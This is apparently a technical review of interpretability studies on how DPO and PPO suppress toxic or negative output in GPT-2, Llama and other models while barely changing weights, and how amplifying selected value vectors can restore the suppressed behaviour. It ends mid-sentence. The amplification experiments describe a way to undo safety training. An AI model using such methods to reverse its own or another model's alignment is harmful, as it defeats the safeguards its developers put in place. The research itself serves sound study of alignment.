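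ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces) edits the same matrices but targets a concept. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, designed it as a substitute for preference training that needs fewer resources, and tested it mainly on toxic language. It replaces the probe with pairs of sentences, one toxic and one not. For each pair, it subtracts the model's internal representation of the non-toxic sentence from that of the toxic one in every layer it will edit. This is meant to cancel what the two sentences share, such as their topic.

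The differences still contain a component that has nothing to do with toxicity. It lies along the average of the harmless sentences, and its projected tokens are commas, "and", "the" and other very frequent items. ProFS removes this component and applies SVD to what is left. It keeps the leading directions $u_1, \dots, u_r$, with $r = 2$ for GPT-2 medium and 10 for the larger models, and deletes them from every value vector in the layer:

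$$W_{\text{edited}} = (I - P)\,W, \qquad P = \sum_{j=1}^{r} u_j u_j^{\top}$$

If ProFS removes a single direction $u = (1, 0)$, the value vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ becomes $(0, 0.8)$. No combination of coefficients, positive or negative, can then make the layer's weight matrix add anything along $u$. ProFS edits every value vector in the layer, so it needs no list of selected neurons and no cut-off at 128 or 256. Attention layers and earlier feed-forward layers can still add to the residual stream along $u$, because ProFS edits only feed-forward layers from the middle of the model upwards (from layer 11 in GPT-2).

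With 500 sentence pairs, ProFS reduced GPT-2's toxicity score from 48.0 to 26.8 per cent, while DPO with 2,000 pairs reduced it to 36.4. ProFS did more harm to the model's general ability, raising perplexity from 29.7 to 32.5, compared with 29.9 for DPO. Skipping the step that removes the frequent-token component lowered toxicity to 9.9 per cent, but perplexity tripled to 94.9 and the model produced gibberish. A low score for the unwanted behaviour therefore does not prove that the edit was precise, because a broken model can also score low. When a behaviour is amplified, a higher score may likewise partly reflect damaged text.

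Uppaal and colleagues also swapped the labels in up to half of the pairs, and ProFS worked almost as well as before, while DPO did not. ProFS tolerates the swaps because they only reverse the signs of the difference vectors, and SVD finds the same directions regardless of sign. It finds the line along which toxic and harmless sentences differ, but not which direction along that line is toxic. That is enough for deletion, which removes both directions. Amplification also requires the sign, because pushing harder in the wrong direction would suppress the behaviour further.

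## What preference training changes in weights and activations

Amplification can restore a behaviour only if the value vectors that promote it remain after training. The most direct way to check is to compare the model's weights and coefficients before and after training. Lee and colleagues did this for toxic language in GPT-2 medium, and a later version of their study added Llama-2-7B, a larger model with gated layers.

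### GPT-2 before and after DPO

Lee and colleagues generated their own preferred and rejected texts for DPO, using sentences from Wikipedia as prompts. They produced the preferred continuations with GPT-2, taking its most probable token at each step. For the rejected ones they used PPLM, which steers a model during generation by shifting its activations towards text that a classifier scores highly, and they used their own toxicity probe as the classifier. They made 24,576 pairs, but training stopped after about 6,700, when the loss on held-out pairs no longer fell.

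DPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 and raised perplexity only slightly. A second measure of quality, the overlap between the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences and the real ones, barely changed, from 0.193 to 0.195. To see where in the model the change takes effect, Lee and colleagues picked 295 prompts after which GPT-2's next word was a particular swear word. They applied the output embeddings to the residual stream at every layer, which gives the probability the word would have if the model stopped there. In the original model, the largest rises in this probability all came from feed-forward layers, and after DPO the probability rose far less. This is a good reason to look for the behaviour in feed-forward layers, although the test covered only one word.

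The weights, however, had hardly changed. Lee and colleagues report a cosine similarity above 0.99 between every parameter of the original model and its counterpart after DPO. This bound is loose by itself, because two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are about 8 degrees apart and differ by 14 per cent of their length. The average "norm difference" gives a much tighter bound. It was below 0.00001, except in the output embeddings, where it was below 0.001. The key and value vectors of the toxic neurons had changed as little as the rest.

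The neurons most closely aligned with the probe had lower mean coefficients after DPO, measured over the 20 tokens each model generated after each of the 1,199 test prompts. Part of this drop may be a result of the milder output rather than its cause. The two models wrote different continuations, so by the tenth token the trained model's neurons were responding to less toxic text.

The choice of training data also makes the drop less surprising. The same probe selected the toxic neurons and steered the rejected continuations, so DPO penalised text that the probe's direction had helped to produce. Pairs from an independent source would have been a stricter test of whether preference training acts on these neurons in particular.

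The fact that these weights are unchanged also doesn't prove that they cause the behaviour. By the same measures, almost every weight in GPT-2 is unchanged, including those unrelated to toxicity, so a neuron's unchanged weights are not evidence of its role. DPO could have reduced toxic output mainly through attention layers or unselected neurons, with the drop in these coefficients as a side effect. Comparing two models, however precisely, cannot rule this out.

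### The offset account

Lee and colleagues suggest how such small changes could deactivate the toxic neurons. If a neuron's key is unchanged but its coefficient is lower, its input $x$ must have changed. They therefore ran both models on the same prompts and subtracted one residual stream from the other, just before the feed-forward layer that contains the neuron. They call this difference, $\delta$, the offset. In layer 19, which contains one of the most toxic value vectors, the offset was fairly consistent across prompts and moved many of the streams out of the region where the neuron was active.

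The offset must come from earlier layers, since nothing else affects the stream at that point apart from the embeddings. Suppose that training changes the value vector of each earlier neuron from $v_i$ to $v_i + d_i$ and leaves its coefficient $m_i$ roughly as it was. The neuron used to add $m_i v_i$ to the stream and now adds $m_i v_i + m_i d_i$. The total change from all earlier feed-forward layers is

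$$\delta = \sum_i m_i d_i$$

Lee and colleagues found that most value vectors had changed in the direction opposite to the offset, more clearly so in the layers just below layer 19. These changes $d_i$ still give small pushes in the direction of the offset, because GELU gives most of GPT-2's neurons small negative coefficients most of the time, and multiplying a change by a negative coefficient reverses its direction.

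Each push is tiny, but there are more than 70,000 neurons below layer 19. In an example with invented numbers, 50,000 of them have an average coefficient of −0.1, and each value vector moves by 0.0003 in the direction opposite to the offset. Each neuron then contributes 0.1 × 0.0003 = 0.00003 along the offset, and together they shift the stream by 1.5. If the toxic neuron's key has a dot product of −0.8 with the unit vector along the offset, $k \cdot x$ falls by 1.2. This matches the drop from 1.5 to 0.3 in the earlier example, which cut the coefficient from 1.40 to 0.19, and it requires no change to the toxic neuron's own weights.

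The paper does not define "norm difference", and whether the real changes are large enough depends on what the term means. If a whole value vector moves by only 0.00001, then 78,000 of them would shift the stream by only 0.13, even if they all pointed the same way and all had a coefficient of −0.17, the lowest that GELU allows. If the figure refers to single entries, a vector with 1,024 entries can move 32 times as far (√1,024), and the limit rises to about 4. The training settings favour the second reading. Lee and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001 and the RMSprop optimiser, which moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. A single step would therefore move a whole value vector by about 0.00003, which is more than the first reading allows for all of training. This estimate is not in the paper, but it suggests that the account is at least arithmetically possible.

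According to Lee and colleagues, spreading the offset over inactive neurons preserves the model's other abilities because no single weight changes much. But if most neurons have negative coefficients on most text, the same offset should also appear on harmless text, where it would act much like a constant added to the residual stream. In the first version of the study, Lee and colleagues asked whether training only the bias terms would give the same result, but they left the question open. Their account could still be right if the offset were nearly constant, but DPO would then have learned something cruder than a way to avoid toxic regions when they come up.

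In support of the offset account, Lee and colleagues show that the value vectors moved against the offset and that their coefficients were mostly negative. They do not add up the products $m_i d_i$ and compare the sum with the measured offset, so the share that comes from attention layers, or from changed coefficients in earlier layers, remains unknown. To test the account, they amplified the toxic neurons in the trained GPT-2, and the toxicity score returned to its original level (0.458). A comparable intervention in Llama-2 restored it only in part. The GPT-2 result confirms that the neurons can still produce the behaviour when they are active enough, but it does not show that DPO worked by silencing them. Yang and colleagues later corrected the offset account on this point.

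In Llama-2, DPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.359 to 0.138, and every parameter again had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to its value before training. Overlap with real Wikipedia text fell from 0.227 to 0.194, so here the training did some damage. Lee and colleagues did not find GPT-2's pattern of value vectors moving against an offset. Instead, they found a drop in both factors of the toxic neurons' coefficients, $\sigma(k \cdot x)$ and $w \cdot x$, which they describe as the model using its gates to turn the neurons off. This description does not explain the drop. Since $k$ and $w$ barely changed, the most likely cause is again a change in $x$, but the study does not trace where that change comes from.

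### Why the weights move so little

Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty keeps the changes small and spreads them over all the layers. They contrast their result with that of Jain and colleagues (2023), who fine-tuned a language model on synthetic tasks. In Lee and colleagues' summary, that model learned "wrappers", which are localised changes in its late layers that adapt the output to each task. Ordinary fine-tuning has no KL penalty to stop the model from making large changes in a few places. The KL penalty is a reasonable guess at the cause, but the two studies also differ in their models, tasks and training data, any of which could explain the contrast.

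Later work has tested the role of the KL penalty more directly. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after preference training or other reinforcement learning, and found that between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights were unchanged to within 0.00001. The share was 81.4 per cent for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO and 80.8 per cent for a Mistral model trained with PPO. After ordinary fine-tuning it was only 6 to 15 per cent. They then used GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores several answers to one prompt against each other, to train the same seven-billion-parameter model with and without a KL penalty. Training left 69.8 per cent of the weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8 per cent without it. SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model,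 left 86.5 per cent unchanged.

So the KL penalty does little to determine how many weights change. It could still affect how far those weights move, which is closer to what Lee and colleagues had in mind, but counting changed weights does not measure this. Clipping is not a convincing explanation for why so many weights stay unchanged either. Mukherjee and colleagues found that clipping the gradient, which caps the size of each update, had little effect on the count. DPO has no equivalent of PPO's own clipping, yet it leaves just as many weights unchanged.

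Their preferred explanation is the training data. If a model trains on text that it would probably have written anyway, it needs little adjustment. PPO trains on the model's own answers by design, and developers often fine-tune a model on the preferred answers before they apply DPO. The comparison covers both kinds of training:

| Model | Training | Data close to the model's own output | Weights unchanged |
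|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Fine-tuning on selected answers of its own | yes | 91.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | yes | 81.4% |
| Zephyr-7B | DPO | no | 7.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | no | 6.8% |

The Zephyr result matters most because it shows that DPO does not always leave the weights largely unchanged. It is also consistent with the GPT-2 experiment, in which the preferred continuations were GPT-2's own most probable text. But several of these models are public releases trained with different learning rates and numbers of steps, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the data.

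Small update steps may explain much of the rest. Most developers run large models in bfloat16, a number format that stores each weight with about two or three significant digits. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) calculated that an update has to exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to change the stored value. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. At a learning rate of 0.000003, typical for reinforcement learning, one step moves a weight by about that amount, so changing the stored value would take about 26 steps in the same direction.

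They confirmed this in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, which they trained on mathematics problems with GRPO and no KL penalty. At each step, about 99 per cent of the weights had a non-zero gradient, but about 99 per cent of the stored weights did not change. The training software also keeps a more precise copy of the weights in which small updates add up, so the share that changes over a whole run is larger. These results undermine a claim by Mukherjee and colleagues that about 70 per cent of the weights remain untouched throughout training, because training probably moved most of those weights by amounts too small for the stored format to record.

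Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, identify a related problem with the earlier count. Its fixed tolerance of 0.00001 treats large and small weights differently, because the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers grows with the size of the number. A weight of 0.0005 can move by two representable steps, about 0.000008, and still count as unchanged. With a tolerance that scales with the weight, they found that 36 to 92 per cent of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. The reinforcement learning used automatically checked answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, rather than preferences. When they raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity in the weight changes disappeared. They also cite a 2025 study by Shenfeld and colleagues in which storing the weights in a 32-bit format had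 the same effect.

Zhu and colleagues think rounding is only part of the explanation, because small updates that kept pointing the same way would eventually add up to a visible change in the precise copy. Something must also determine which weights keep moving. Five models trained from the same starting point, on different data and with different algorithms, changed many of the same weights. In the matrix that holds the value vectors of one middle layer, the average overlap between two runs (the weights changed in both as a share of those changed in either) was 0.585, well above the 0.453 expected by chance, though the runs still differed in many of the weights they changed. Zhu and colleagues attribute the overlap to the geometry of the original model. Reinforcement learning tends not to change the directions in which a weight matrix acts most strongly, while ordinary fine-tuning does.

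The learning rate alone nearly guarantees that GPT-2's weights would barely change, as Lee and colleagues found. They trained on about 6,700 pairs in batches of four, or about 1,700 steps. At roughly 0.000001 per step, a weight could move by about 0.002 if every step pushed it in the same direction, and by much less if the updates partly cancelled. The short run and small steps are enough to explain why all the weights stayed close to their original values, without assuming that the KL penalty protected the toxic neurons or that DPO selectively bypassed them. A longer run with larger steps might have changed the value vectors themselves, in which case amplifying them later could have had less effect.

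The studies agree less on where the changes occur. Mukherjee and colleagues found them spread evenly over nearly all the layers and matrices, apart from layer normalisation, which hardly changed. The changes to each matrix also had almost full rank (99.8 per cent of the maximum for the Llama model trained with DPO), so they were not confined to a few directions. If the 18.6 per cent of that model's weights that changed were scattered evenly, about 760 of a value vector's 4,096 entries would change. Almost every value vector would then change slightly, as the offset account requires. *Sparsity Curse* (2026), however, reports that most updates from reinforcement learning fall in the intermediate layers. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, found the largest changes mostly in the deepest layers of small models. These results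 need not contradict each other, since the first two studies count changed weights and Marks and colleagues measure the total distance that a layer's weights moved. Still, it is unsafe to assume that preference training always spreads its effect evenly.

### Political neutrality and film reviews

Toxicity is a convenient case because its vocabulary is distinctive. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) looks for the same pattern in political opinion by comparing two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model has only learned to continue text, while the Instruct model has also had instruction tuning and preference training. When asked to continue "The Heritage Foundation promotes...", the base model writes in the foundation's own voice about free enterprise and limited government, but the Instruct model introduces it as a conservative think tank and lists its positions.

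Tam measured the difference with a probe that separates Republican from Democratic tweets using the residual stream at layer 18, trained on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. On 84 prompts, the base model's scores ranged from −0.5 to 1.25 and the Instruct model's from −0.01 to 0.39, less than a quarter of the base model's range. Tam also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Five features corresponded to political content, such as attacks on President Biden or advocacy of progressive laws. They were active on some of the prompts in the base model, but all five were zero on all 84 prompts in the Instruct model.

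This resembles the drop in GPT-2's toxic coefficients, but Tam's comparison of the base and Instruct models has weaknesses. The probe came from the Instruct model's activations, and Tam acknowledges that the base model's scores on it may not measure partisanship. Instruction tuning alone could explain part of the change, since a model that has learned to answer questions will describe the Heritage Foundation where a base model continues the sentence. The features were also not very specific. One associated with social justice was active on prompts about healthy breakfasts and buying a car. Tam did not compare the models' weights, so the study does not show whether the weights that produce partisan text remain.

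In a more informative experiment, Tam added single feature directions to the residual stream at layer 18 while each model wrote. On political prompts, the base model's text followed the added direction, while the Instruct model's text stayed balanced. Tam concludes that preference training cuts the causal path from the partisan direction to the output, and that the direction itself survives because the probe score shifts by the same amount in both models. The equal shift is not evidence that the direction survives, because adding $\alpha d$ to any vector changes its dot product with the probe's direction $u$ by exactly $\alpha\,(d \cdot u)$, whatever the model has learned. The claim that training cuts the causal path is also too strong, because earlier research that Tam cites changed the Instruct model's political stance by steering along the whole partisan direction. Still, the failure of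 the single features matters for amplification, because it shows that a direction that produces a behaviour before training may have little effect on the output afterwards, perhaps because later layers no longer respond to it in the same way.

Marks and colleagues used PPO to train three small models, with 70 to 160 million parameters, to continue IMDb film reviews more positively. The reward came from a list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4, such as 3.1 for "great" and −2.5 for "bad". The reward for a text was the sum of its words' ratings divided by five, limited to between −10 and 10. Because the reward for every word is known, Marks and colleagues could check how much of it the models' activations reflect. They took the five feed-forward layers whose weights had changed most, passed their activations through sparse autoencoders and trained a probe to recover the ratings.

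The probe gave the correct sign to 76 to 82 per cent of positive words and 84 to 92 per cent of negative ones, but it was poor at telling strong words from mild ones. Its rank correlation with the true ratings was 0.093 for the largest model and lower for the other two, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. "Precious", for example, has a rating of 2.7, but the probe gave it −0.81. In a separate experiment with DPO and other preference data, probes that only had to distinguish positive from negative feedback were right at least 99.8 per cent of the time. These accuracies cover only the trained models. A model without preference training may separate such texts just as well, so the result does not show that the training created the distinction.

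Marks and colleagues did compare their smallest model before and after training it with a sentiment classifier as the reward. They had GPT-4 describe 50 features of each version, and it linked 13 of the original model's features and 21 of the trained model's to opinions about films. They warn that the descriptions are unreliable, because every text in the sample was a film review and GPT-4 could not tell a feature for criticism in general from one for criticism of films. When they removed features that GPT-4 had linked to the training goal, the average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model and from 2.07 to 1.96 in another, and did not change in the third. The features therefore account for only a small part of what PPO taught these models, and Marks and colleagues say that their method does not explain the mechanism. Explaining it requires looking at the neurons that promote negative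 words, as Anand and Getzen did in a GPT-2 trained with PPO.

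## Amplifying negative-sentiment vectors in a PPO-trained GPT-2

Anand and Getzen used film reviews to study whether PPO removes negative sentiment from GPT-2 or only keeps it out of the text the model generates. They did the work in the spring of 2024 as the final project for a course on sequential decision making at Brown University. Their preprint is short and omits much that a longer study would report, but Anand's project page, *hacking-gpt*, fills some of the gaps.

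The starting model was a GPT-2 already trained on film reviews from the IMDb collection. The paper does not name the version, but its neuron numbers go up to 3,047 and its layer numbers stay below 12, which fits the smallest GPT-2. That model has 12 layers, numbered from 0, with 3,072 neurons each, for a total of 36,864 value vectors. DistilBERT, a small classifier trained on the same collection, rated how positive each generated text was from 0 to 1, and PPO used this rating as the reward.

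According to *hacking-gpt*, the model wrote 40 tokens per prompt, and PPO made four passes over each batch of 128 texts, with the usual clipping margin of 20 per cent. The KL coefficient started at 0.001. At that value, the penalty for a text 20 times as probable under the trained model as under the reference model is 0.003, which is tiny compared with a sentiment score between 0 and 1. Unless the coefficient rose a great deal during training, the KL penalty did almost nothing to keep the model close to the reference model.

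On prompts kept out of training, the mean sentiment score rose from 0.27 to 0.80. The starting score is surprisingly low for a model trained on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. The prompts may have leaned negative, as those for another of the paper's tests did by design. *hacking-gpt* also lists the same DistilBERT classifier as the measure of success, so part of the rise could come from phrases that this classifier overrates. A second classifier, or a few human readers, would have shown whether it did.

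### What PPO changed

Anand and Getzen list six negative value vectors from layers 6 to 9, in the second half of the model. One promotes "bad", "horrendous" and "problematic", and another promotes "fail", "Fail" and "Wrong". PPO did not change the top three tokens for any of the six.

Almost all the weights that PPO modified had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 to their original values. That corresponds to an angle of at most about 1.1 degrees, or a change of at most about 2 per cent of a vector's length. When PPO could change only two or four layers, the similarity was slightly lower, but for most weights it was still above 0.9995, which corresponds to a change of less than about 3 per cent.

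These figures may not cover the negative vectors. The comparison code on *hacking-gpt* reads only layers 10 and 11, which contain none of the six listed vectors. If the published figure came from that code, the unchanged tokens are the only direct evidence that the negative vectors survived. They are weaker evidence than cosine similarity, because a vector can change noticeably and keep the same top three tokens. Still, the other studies of preference training make it likely that the vectors in layers 6 to 9 changed as little as the rest.

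Anand and Getzen conclude that PPO learns a "wrapper" around the model, similar to the offset in the DPO study of toxicity, and leaves the negative concepts stored in the weights. They looked for signs of this wrapper in the activations, first using the logit lens to read off word probabilities at each layer, as in the toxicity study. Negative words were generally less prominent after PPO. When PPO had trained all the layers, the drop appeared throughout the model and not just near the end.

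Then they measured the activations of the ten most negative value vectors on prompts that tend to produce negative reviews. If PPO had worked by turning these neurons down, all or most of the activations should have fallen, but some rose. The paper calls this surprising and suggests that the choice of vectors was partly random, which may be right, since a probe's top ten can easily include neurons that have little to do with film reviews. A rise is also hard to interpret from differences alone, because an activation that moves from −0.15 to −0.05 has risen without promoting anything.

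PPO may instead have worked mostly through other neurons. It could have strengthened positive words elsewhere in the model, or changed how later layers respond, while the negative neurons changed little. The logit lens cannot distinguish these possibilities because it shows only the sum of all earlier contributions.

### Tenfold scaling

Anand and Getzen were unsure whether amplification would work after this result. They multiplied the contribution of the top negative vectors by ten, and the mean sentiment score fell from 0.80 to 0.43. The restored share is the part of PPO's effect that the scaling reversed:

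$$\frac{0.80 - 0.43}{0.80 - 0.27} = \frac{0.37}{0.53} \approx 0.70$$

The paper does not calculate this share. Rounding in the three published scores alone would allow anything from 68 to 72 per cent.

The paper goes too far in describing the outputs as negative, because their mean score of 0.43 is close to the middle of the scale, even if about 70 per cent of the behaviour has returned. That mean could come from a mixture in which somewhat more than half of the reviews are clearly negative, or from texts that the classifier cannot clearly label as positive or negative. The paper shows the spread of scores before and after PPO but not after the scaling, so there is no way to tell which it was.

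Suppose the scaling had broken the model, and the classifier gave the resulting nonsense an average score of 0.5. The restored share would then be 0.30/0.53, or 57 per cent, even though the model had written no negative reviews. Real classifiers do not reliably give nonsense a score of 0.5, so this is only a rough baseline. Still, a restored share of 70 per cent is less impressive than it looks when the original score is below the middle of the scale and the trained score is above it.

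The project page doesn't make clear whether the intervention multiplied coefficients or key vectors. *hacking-gpt* describes scaling the activations in layers 6 to 9, which would mean the coefficients, but the paper's closing discussion mentions key vectors. The code on the page multiplies entries of the whole layer's output, selecting them by neuron number. That output has only 768 entries in this model, and some of the neuron numbers are higher, such as 2,394, so this code cannot have produced the result.

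### Missing controls

The most useful missing test is to scale the same vectors in the original model, before PPO. Scaling cut the odds of a positive score from 4 to 1 (a score of 0.80) to about 0.75 to 1 (0.43), a factor of 5.3. If the same factor applied to the original model, its score would fall from 0.27 to about 0.07. This estimate is crude because it treats a mean score as a single probability. But a result near 0.07 would mean that scaling these vectors pushes any review-writing GPT-2 towards negative text by about the same amount, whether or not PPO had suppressed anything. If PPO had turned the neurons down, they would be more active in the original model, so scaling should have a larger effect there.

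The paper also does not report the effect of scaling randomly chosen value vectors from the same layers by ten. If that also lowered the score to about 0.43, choosing vectors with the probe would have made no difference, and the fall would show only that large disturbances undo PPO's effect. A single random set would not be enough, because results can vary between sets. In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) intervened at different places in a 14-billion-parameter model to make it answer from a supplied document instead of from memory. Three random choices of place gave success rates of 61, 68 and 75 per cent. Two deliberate ways of choosing gave 73 and 75 per cent, and only the best method, at 84 per cent, was clearly ahead of the best random choice. Their setup favoured random places more than plain scaling would, because they trained the intervention after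 choosing where to put it.

Perplexity after the scaling, or a few sample reviews, would show whether the model still wrote sentences. *CANS* (2026), a method for steering models by rescaling their neurons, limits the factors to between 0.25 and 1.75 for two of the three behaviours it targets. Without the limit, a few factors in a four-billion-parameter model would differ from 1 by more than 20, and in one case by more than 42, which can take the model outside the range where the method's approximations are reliable. The limit affected at most 0.352 per cent of neurons, so nearly all the useful adjustments were already small. This doesn't show that tenfold scaling breaks GPT-2, but it is a good reason to check the text. Testing smaller factors would also have helped, because damage would be a less likely explanation if the score had fallen steadily as the vectors were doubled and tripled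 than if it had dropped suddenly near ten.

The paper reports scaling the "top k" vectors but doesn't give k. It was probably ten, the number used in the activation comparison, in a later experiment and as the default in the listing code on *hacking-gpt*. Ten vectors would be 0.03 per cent of the total, and it would be remarkable if so few could reverse most of PPO's effect. The same page also ranks a longer list of 128 vectors. If all 128, spread over several layers, were multiplied by ten, a large change in the output would be much less surprising.

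The study reports one PPO run and no margin of error. Chance variation in the test texts is unlikely to explain the whole drop. If the test had used 100 prompts and nearly every review had scored close to 0 or 1, the standard error of the mean would be about 0.05, and the drop of 0.37 is many times that. But 0.43 would then be less than two standard errors from 0.5, so the data could not show that the scaled model wrote mostly negative reviews. Relying on one training run is a separate problem, because PPO can reach a high reward in several ways, and a model that reached 0.80 in another way might respond differently to the same scaling.

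### A reward for moving the weights

If PPO leaves the negative weights in place, one remedy is to pay it for changing them. Anand and Getzen added a term to the reward, which became

$$R = R_{\text{sentiment}} - \lambda_1 R_{\mathrm{KL}} + \lambda_2 \sum_{w \in N} \lVert w - w_{\text{original}} \rVert$$

where $N$ is a set of ten negative weight vectors, and the last part adds up how far each has moved from its original position. They set $\lambda_2$ to 0.0001 and also tried other values. The weights did change, but no setting changed them enough to remove the negative information while keeping the output stable. When $\lambda_2$ was too high, the model lost the ability to write normal language. The paper still considers the approach a good one and blames the lack of a thorough search for the right value.

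A better search would probably not have helped, for two reasons that the paper does not discuss. One is that the formula rewards distance, and distance is not removal. Take a value vector with two entries, the first of which measures its push towards negative words, and let it start at (1, 0):

| New value vector | Distance moved | Push towards negative words |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 2 |
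| (−1, 0) | 2 | −1 |
| (1, 5) | 5 | 1 |

Deleting the vector earns the same reward as doubling it. The change in the last row earns the most reward but does not alter the push towards negative words. A real model has far more directions in which a vector can move without reducing that push. A random step in 768 dimensions has a component of about 3.6 per cent of its length (1/√768) along any given direction, so a vector could move by its whole length and keep nearly all of its negative push. The reward also has no upper limit, so the model can always earn more by moving the vectors further, whatever the effect on its language. Penalising the vectors' component along the negative direction would avoid these problems, at least for the vectors in the set.

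The other reason concerns how PPO learns. At any moment the ten weight vectors have moved by some fixed amount, so every text in a batch receives the same bonus $B$. The basic policy gradient multiplies each text's reward by the gradient of its log-probability and averages over the texts the model writes. The bonus therefore contributes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,B\,\nabla \log \pi(y) = B \sum_y \nabla \pi(y) = B\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

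The first step uses $\pi\,\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi$, and the last follows because the probabilities of all texts always add up to one. On average, then, the bonus does not push the weights in any direction. The paper's definition of the advantage leads to the same conclusion, because the advantage measures how much better a text is than other possible texts, and a bonus that all of them receive does not change that difference.

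The argument assumes that the training software treats rewards as fixed numbers, as PPO normally does. Anand and Getzen write that they added the term at the end of each generated text, together with the sentiment score, which is consistent with this assumption. If the software had differentiated the term directly, the term would have pushed each vector away from its starting point with constant strength, in whatever direction the vector first moved.

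They observed that the weights moved and that a high $\lambda_2$ broke the text, and both are compatible with a zero average. PPO compares each reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward, which takes time to adjust when the bonus changes. Until it adjusts, every text scores better or worse than expected, and each update changes the probability of whatever the model happened to write. These updates cancel out over many texts but not within a batch of 128, and clipping makes the cancellation less exact. A larger $\lambda_2$ therefore adds more noise to all the weights, including those that keep the language fluent.

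At the paper's stated setting, even this effect must have been small. The ten vectors together would have had to move by 1,000, or 100 each, to earn as much reward as a 0.1 rise in sentiment, and 100 is many times the length of a typical value vector in GPT-2. The failure of this remedy is therefore little evidence of whether training can remove negative value vectors, because the reward was not aimed at removing them.

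### EleutherAI's model of negative reviews

The research group EleutherAI had earlier run nearly the opposite experiment with the same tools. It took a small GPT-2 that wrote film reviews and used PPO to make the reviews negative, with a DistilBERT classifier's probability of "negative" as the reward. Training changed only the last two layers, 10 and 11, which is the software's default. The group then took a single prompt, "This movie was really", and measured the score of "bad" minus the score of "good" as the next word. Before training the difference was −0.09, so the two words were almost equally likely. Afterwards it was 2.02, making "bad" about 7.5 times as probable as "good".

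The two models were necessarily identical up to layer 9. They began to differ in the middle of layer 10 and diverged further in layer 11. In the trained model, the feed-forward layer of layer 10 contributed most to the difference. Heads 4 and 9, two of the attention heads that work in parallel in layer 10, also behaved differently after training.

To find which parts cause the negative bias, EleutherAI copied activations from the trained model into the original one, a method called activation patching. Copying both heads together changed the original model's prediction from "good" to "bad", which EleutherAI counts as a successful recreation of the bias. This test is easy to pass, because the original model's difference was only −0.09 and training had moved it by 2.10, so recreating 5 per cent of the change would be enough. EleutherAI acknowledges that the patch did not recover the whole effect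 and that one prompt is a limited test. The post's summary also names the wrong second head, in layer 11 instead of layer 10.

The post also reports that only the last word of the prompt matters much, a result that follows largely from the design. The model's prediction comes from the last position, and when training has changed only two layers, changes at other positions have little opportunity to reach it.

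In this experiment, PPO strongly shifted the sentiment of film reviews without changing layers 6 to 9, where Anand and Getzen's negative vectors lie. On any given text, the neurons in those layers had exactly the same coefficients after training as before. PPO therefore does not need to make the negative neurons more or less active to change the tone of a review, which makes the odd result that some of them became more active less puzzling.

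Anand and Getzen also trained a version of their model in which PPO could change only two layers, which would allow a cleaner test of amplification. If these were the last two layers, as is the default, PPO could not have deactivated the vectors in layers 6 to 9, so scaling those vectors could not reactivate them. If scaling them lowered sentiment from 0.80 to 0.43, it would have to do so by overpowering PPO's changes in the later layers. The paper does not report this test.

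### Sentiment studies from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the scaling experiment by October 2026, but two later studies examine sentiment in GPT-2 by other means. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, Hatua (2025) used the 12-layer model without preference training and patched activations between sentences of opposite sentiment, one layer at a time. Swapping a word such as "wonderful" for its opposite had the largest effect in layers 0 to 3. For changes of context, such as negation or sarcasm, the effect peaked either in those layers or in layers 8 to 11.

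Three of the six negative vectors in Anand and Getzen's list are in layers 6 and 7, where Hatua found no peaks. Both results can be true, because patching measured how the model recognises the sentiment of a finished sentence, whereas a value vector affects the words that come next. Hatua's study is also small, and it lists 14 types of context but reports results for 15. Still, it offers no independent support for the idea that GPT-2 handles negative sentiment in its middle layers.

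Zhang and colleagues froze all the weights of GPT-2-large and trained small additions to the output of four attention heads, using 2,048 IMDb prompts. Unlike Anand and Getzen, they reported both sentiment and how far the output had moved from the original model's. Their additions matched the sentiment score of a DPO-trained model with a slightly smaller shift, a KL divergence of about 0.0166 per token compared with 0.0183. Changing the output of four heads was therefore enough to match DPO's effect on sentiment, although DPO could have changed the model in quite different ways. Similarly, amplifying a set of value vectors can restore most of a sentiment score even if PPO suppressed it elsewhere in the model.

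## How much of the suppression the selected neurons explain

Yang and colleagues used activation patching to measure how much of the suppression of toxic language went through particular neurons. For each of four models they had trained with DPO, they copied only the change in those neurons' activations into the original model and measured how far toxicity fell. The neurons most closely aligned with the toxicity probe accounted for between 2.5 and 24 per cent of the reduction.

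### Patching 256 neurons

Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B on the preference pairs that Lee and colleagues had generated, at ten times the learning rate. They used the same 1,199 prompts but scored the continuations with a different detector, Detoxify, so their scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

In each model, they selected the 256 value vectors with the highest cosine similarity to a newly trained probe. They averaged each selected neuron's coefficient in the DPO-trained model over all prompts and 20 generated tokens per prompt. Then they ran the original model with the 256 coefficients set to those averages. If DPO worked entirely by turning these neurons down, this should reduce toxicity about as much as DPO does.

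In GPT-2, the patch lowered the score from 0.545 to 0.465, and DPO lowered it to 0.210. The neurons' share of the reduction is therefore

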